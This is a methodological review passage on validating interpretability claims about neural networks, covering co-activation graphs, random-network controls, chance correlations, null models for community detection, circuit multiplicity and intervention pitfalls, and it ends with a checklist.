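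"Knowledge extraction" can also mean asking a language model questions about the world and storing its answers as a knowledge graph. One answer might become "Austin – is the capital of – Texas". An attribution graph for the Dallas prompt instead shows that the "Texas" features contributed to the answer "Austin".

An atlas can confirm the first statement, which is about geography. Testing the second requires intervening on the network, because it is a claim about how the network works. A model could name the right capital by recalling a memorised sentence, or go through sensible intermediate steps and still name the wrong one.

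In 2021, researchers used fill-in-the-blank sentences to build knowledge graphs from RoBERTa, a language model in the BERT family. They did this at several stages of its early training and compared the graphs to see what the model had learned by each one. They also compared different versions of BERT. This method shows what a model can output at a given time, but not which of its units produce the answer.

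Hu, Nguyen and colleagues have since applied the method on a much larger scale. To build GPTKB, which they introduced in 2024, they asked GPT-4o mini about one person, then about the people, places and things named in its answers, and so on. The result contains more than 100 million statements about some 2.9 million subjects.

A graph of this kind meets the requirements for a knowledge representation more easily than a co-activation graph does. Its nodes stand for things in the world, its edges have names, and a program can combine "Dallas is in Texas" with "Austin is the capital of Texas". But its statements can be false, and the model might answer differently if someone reworded the question.

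The graph may also contain contradictions. If it gives one person two birthplaces and a rule allows only one, the knowledge base has no models in the logician's sense. The definition in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* then rules out every network as a neural model of it, including the one that produced the answers. Researchers would have to remove the contradictions first, and the cleaned graph would no longer be an exact record of the network's answers.

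## Checking that the graph describes the network

Horta and colleagues' key hypothesis is that the knowledge in a co-activation graph reflects what the network learned in training. But the same steps produce a graph from any table of numbers, including the activations of a network that has learned nothing, and someone who looks for patterns in that graph will probably find some.

Brain imaging has a well-known example of this problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon that predicted which situations were emotional, because it made many comparisons without correcting for how many would succeed by chance.

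*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT network whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict this from the activations. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations. The paper considers it harder to deal with effects that are far too large to be due to chance but also appear in a random network. The modularity of 0.22 in Horta's untrained network is probably such an effect. The paper also cites work in which saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuits (parts of a network that researchers think produce one behaviour) gave plausible explanations of random networks.

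### Seven tests

Each of these tests detects a different failure.

1. Give the same architecture random weights and build its graph. Structure that also appears there doesn't come from training.
2. Train a network on shuffled labels and build its graph. If "sandal" and "sneaker" still share a community, the reason can't be that the network learned what the two classes have in common.
3. Build the graph again from new inputs. Edges that disappear belonged to the first sample.
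4. Train a second network from other starting weights. Groupings that change are accidents of one training run. The units of two networks don't correspond to each other, so the comparison has to use the classes.
5. Repeat the analysis over a range of thresholds, such as 0.2 to 0.5. This detects findings that depend on the choice of 0.3.
6. Use another community algorithm, or another measure of correlation. A grouping that only Louvain finds may be a product of Louvain.
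7. Intervene on the network. This detects structure that is real but that the network doesn't use.

Horta and colleagues' ten runs of Louvain on the CIFAR-10 graph don't replace any of these tests.

One random network is too few for the first test. If a trained network scores higher than all B random networks, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), the smallest possible in this comparison. With Horta's single untrained network, that is 0.5, however large the gap in modularity. Twenty random networks would bring it just below 0.05. They need no training, so the computation for CIFAR-10 would be 200,000 classifications and twenty sets of correlations.

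*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons that need little computation. A researcher can randomise one block of layers and leave the rest trained, or use a copy of the network from partway through training. They can also apply a random rotation, which mixes a layer's units without losing information. If the classes group just as well after the rotation, the grouping doesn't depend on the individual units.

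Researchers should choose the thresholds and algorithms before they see any results, and report all of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices in work on circuits and concludes that the evidence doesn't hold up under defensible changes to the analysis. It also warns that flexibility in the analysis can make an explanation look stable when it isn't.

### Edges that appear by chance

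Two unrelated units rarely have a measured correlation of exactly zero. Over n independent inputs, the correlation varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1), and its distribution is close to normal unless n is very small.

With 50 inputs, the standard error is about 0.14, so a threshold of 0.3 is 2.1 standard errors above zero, and 1.8% of unrelated pairs would pass it. The CIFAR-10 graph has about 8 million pairs.

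| Inputs | Standard error | Edges expected if all pairs were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | about 140,000 |
| 100 | 0.10 | about 11,000 |
| 200 | 0.07 | fewer than 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | practically none |

The real graph has 184,144 edges, so chance could account for most of them if Horta and colleagues used 50 test images, and for none if they used the full test set. They don't say how many they used, but even a few hundred would have been enough to rule out chance as the main source.

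These figures assume that the inputs are independent. Ten near-identical photographs of one sandal provide little more evidence than a single photograph, and neighbouring tokens in a text aren't independent either, so the effective number of inputs can be much smaller than the number of rows in the table.

**The mix of classes.** A correlation can be far too strong for chance and still reflect only which classes are in the sample. Suppose two units have nothing to do with each other among sandals, or among other clothes, but both are more active on sandals. Let p be the share of sandals in the sample and d the difference in average activation, measured in standard deviations within a class. Pearson's correlation between the units is then

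r = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

If d is 2, the correlation is 0.50 when 50% of the images are sandals, 0.26 when 10% are, and 0.07 when 2% are. With a threshold of 0.3, the graph has an edge between the units only for the first sample, although the network is the same for all three.

Whether this matters depends on what the edge is used to claim. It is reasonable evidence that both units respond to sandals, which is what someone comparing classes wants to know, but not that the units work together on any particular image. A researcher can test for that by shuffling each unit's activations among images of the same class and recomputing the correlation. The shuffle keeps each unit's class averages but removes any relationship between the units within a class, so any correlation that remains comes from the mix of classes.

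### A null model for correlations

Standard modularity compares a graph with a randomly rewired one, in which any edge could have gone anywhere. Most of these rewired graphs couldn't have come from any set of activations, because correlations constrain one another. If one unit correlates very strongly with two others, those two must also correlate with each other. Correlation graphs therefore tend to contain triangles of strongly correlated units whether or not the network has meaningful groups.

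MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, worked out what the standard formula does to a full table of correlations. Its chance term becomes

kᵢkⱼ/(2m) = r(i, total) · r(j, total)

where "total" is the sum of all the units' activations, after each has been scaled to the same mean and variance. The formula therefore expects two units to correlate if each follows the crowd, even when the right expectation for unrelated units is zero.

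The error is largest when groups differ in size. In one of their examples, 1,000 series form eight groups, the largest with 502 members and the next with 246. Members of the same group correlate perfectly, and members of different groups don't correlate at all. Yet the standard formula gives an expected correlation of 0.37 between the two largest groups and 0.75 inside the largest. The correlations inside the largest group exceed the expected value by only 0.25, so the group is hard to detect even though its members correlate perfectly. With eight equal groups, the expected value is 0.125 everywhere, which does no harm.

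In an example this clean, the standard formula would still separate the groups, because pairs inside a group stay above the expected value and pairs between groups fall below it. The bias is more likely to matter when the correlations are weak and noisy, as they are in a co-activation graph with a threshold of 0.3. Changing the resolution setting doesn't remove the bias, because it multiplies every expected value by the same factor.

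MacMahon and Garlaschelli propose to split the table of correlations into three parts:

C = C(noise) + C(groups) + C(global)

A correlation table is a sum of separate patterns of joint variation, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength. For N unrelated units and T inputs, both large, random matrix theory predicts that all the eigenvalues lie between (1 − √(N/T))² and (1 + √(N/T))². Patterns below the upper limit count as noise. The strongest pattern is the global part if it moves everything together. The paper used stock prices. For 445 American stocks over 2,500 days, the largest eigenvalue was about 175, far above the limit of about 2, because most stocks rise and fall with the market. In an image classifier, the picture's contrast might have a similar effect by making most units more active at once. The new modularity subtracts the noise and the global part and uses what remains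 to find communities.

For the CIFAR-10 graph's 4,012 units and 10,000 test images, the noise limit would be about 2.7. The method needs more inputs than units, so a few hundred images would be too few. Since Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, the method should also work on Horta's edge weights, provided the weak and negative ones are still included. MacMahon and Garlaschelli adapted Louvain to handle negative values, so community detection is no longer a reason to discard negative weights, though PageRank still is.

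Their null model may be too strict. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) tested the version that subtracts both noise and the global part on five data sets, and found no significant communities in any of them. Whether a graph has communities can therefore depend on the null model. For co-activation graphs, it would make sense to report the result under two or three null models and run the same calculation on the random networks.

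### When several explanations fit

The two divisions of the CIFAR-10 graph, with their equal modularity, are already an example of descriptions that fit equally well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and computed whether exactly one input was 1. They found 85 circuits in it, meaning subnetworks that gave the right answers by themselves. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read its units as logic gates such as "and" or "or". Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in spare connections, which the definition of a circuit allows. The readings are a more serious problem, because many of them describe different algorithms.

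The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five units, and no network had exactly one reading. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer readings, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Large models compute many functions, so they may also have fewer. But a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

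In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, or sets of connections, in the language model GPT-2 that can work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They found two circuits that each did this with 100% accuracy with everything else switched off. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. They conclude that such circuits are meaningful, but that no single one should be called *the* mechanism.

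It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both sets. When the researchers switched off the first set instead, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although 1,193 connections of the second set were still in place. Either the 96 connections shared by both sets are crucial, or the second set works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In the latter case, the second set shows what GPT-2 can be made to do rather than what it normally does, which is a weaker finding.

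Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) partly answer this worry in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five sizes of the language model Pythia for a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D" and later has to continue "A B C" with "D". Circuits extracted using rare tokens looked different from those extracted using common ones, but each kind also worked on the other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a control, they trained small networks that did use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

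So different circuits can be different samples of one computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Someone building a co-activation graph could do the same with many samples of images, keeping the edges that pass the threshold in most samples.

People disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different things but make identical predictions. Any description that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that anyone who believes the network implements one particular algorithm still needs evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

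The network, the inputs and the threshold determine exactly one co-activation graph, because its edges are measurements. Ambiguity begins when someone divides the graph into communities, names them, or says which units produce an answer.

### Interventions that can mislead

Intervening on a unit gives the best evidence that a network uses it, but the result needs the right comparison. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Most researchers would conclude that the 12 neurons help the model recall capitals.

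Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the values they had on other capital questions, and almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question. The model depended on that constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular city.

Horta's removal test has this weakness, since it switches units off completely. A unit with a high PageRank could matter only because later layers depend on a steady signal from it. To test whether a unit carries information about sandals, a researcher could give the network an image of a sandal, replace the unit's activation with the one it has for a coat, and see whether the answer changes. The researcher should compare the result with the same swap on random units from the same layer.

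A second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as Eiffel Tower, France, Paris. Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was the intermediate step, and a model that had answered "Paris" now answered "France". This worked in most of the chains for three small models, and never with random neurons. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results.

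A successful intervention shows that a group of units can change the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses that such a result doesn't show that the network needs the group, or that no other group would have the same effect. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour, so an investigator should report how much a group of units leaves unexplained.

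### Whether the graph helps anyone

A graph could pass all seven tests and still be useless to its reader. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies that found people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, and the average node in the CIFAR-10 graph has far more neighbours than that.

Horta and colleagues considered a direct quantitative comparison with other explanation methods impossible at the time of their 2021 evaluation. The evaluation also had no participants, so it can't show whether people would predict the network's mistakes better with the graph than without it. Ngan and colleagues' chest X-ray study comes closer to such a test for rules, since a clinician corrected them, but it evaluated the classifiers rather than the clinician's understanding.

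A suitable experiment would ask participants to predict the network's answers for new images. One group would see the co-activation graph's communities and shared neighbours, another would see the confusion matrix, and a third would see neither. The network should get half of the images wrong, because otherwise participants could do well by naming what they see. If each question offers two answers and the graph raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, the study would need about 390 predictions per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each participant made many predictions.

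### Checklist

| Claim | Result that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Two units are related | their correlation is far above chance and reappears on new inputs |
| They are related beyond sharing a class | shuffling activations within each class removes most of the correlation |
| The groups come from learning | they score higher than in at least 20 random networks, and classes with related meanings don't group together after training on shuffled labels |
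| The groups are typical of this architecture and data | the same classes group together in several training runs |
| The groups don't depend on the analysis | they persist over thresholds, algorithms and null models chosen in advance |
| The network uses these units to recognise sandals | on real sandals, giving them activations from other classes changes the answer more often than the same swap on random units in the same layers |
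| Only these units do the job | a search for other groups with the same effect finds none |
| The graph helps people | they predict or repair the network better with it than with a confusion matrix |
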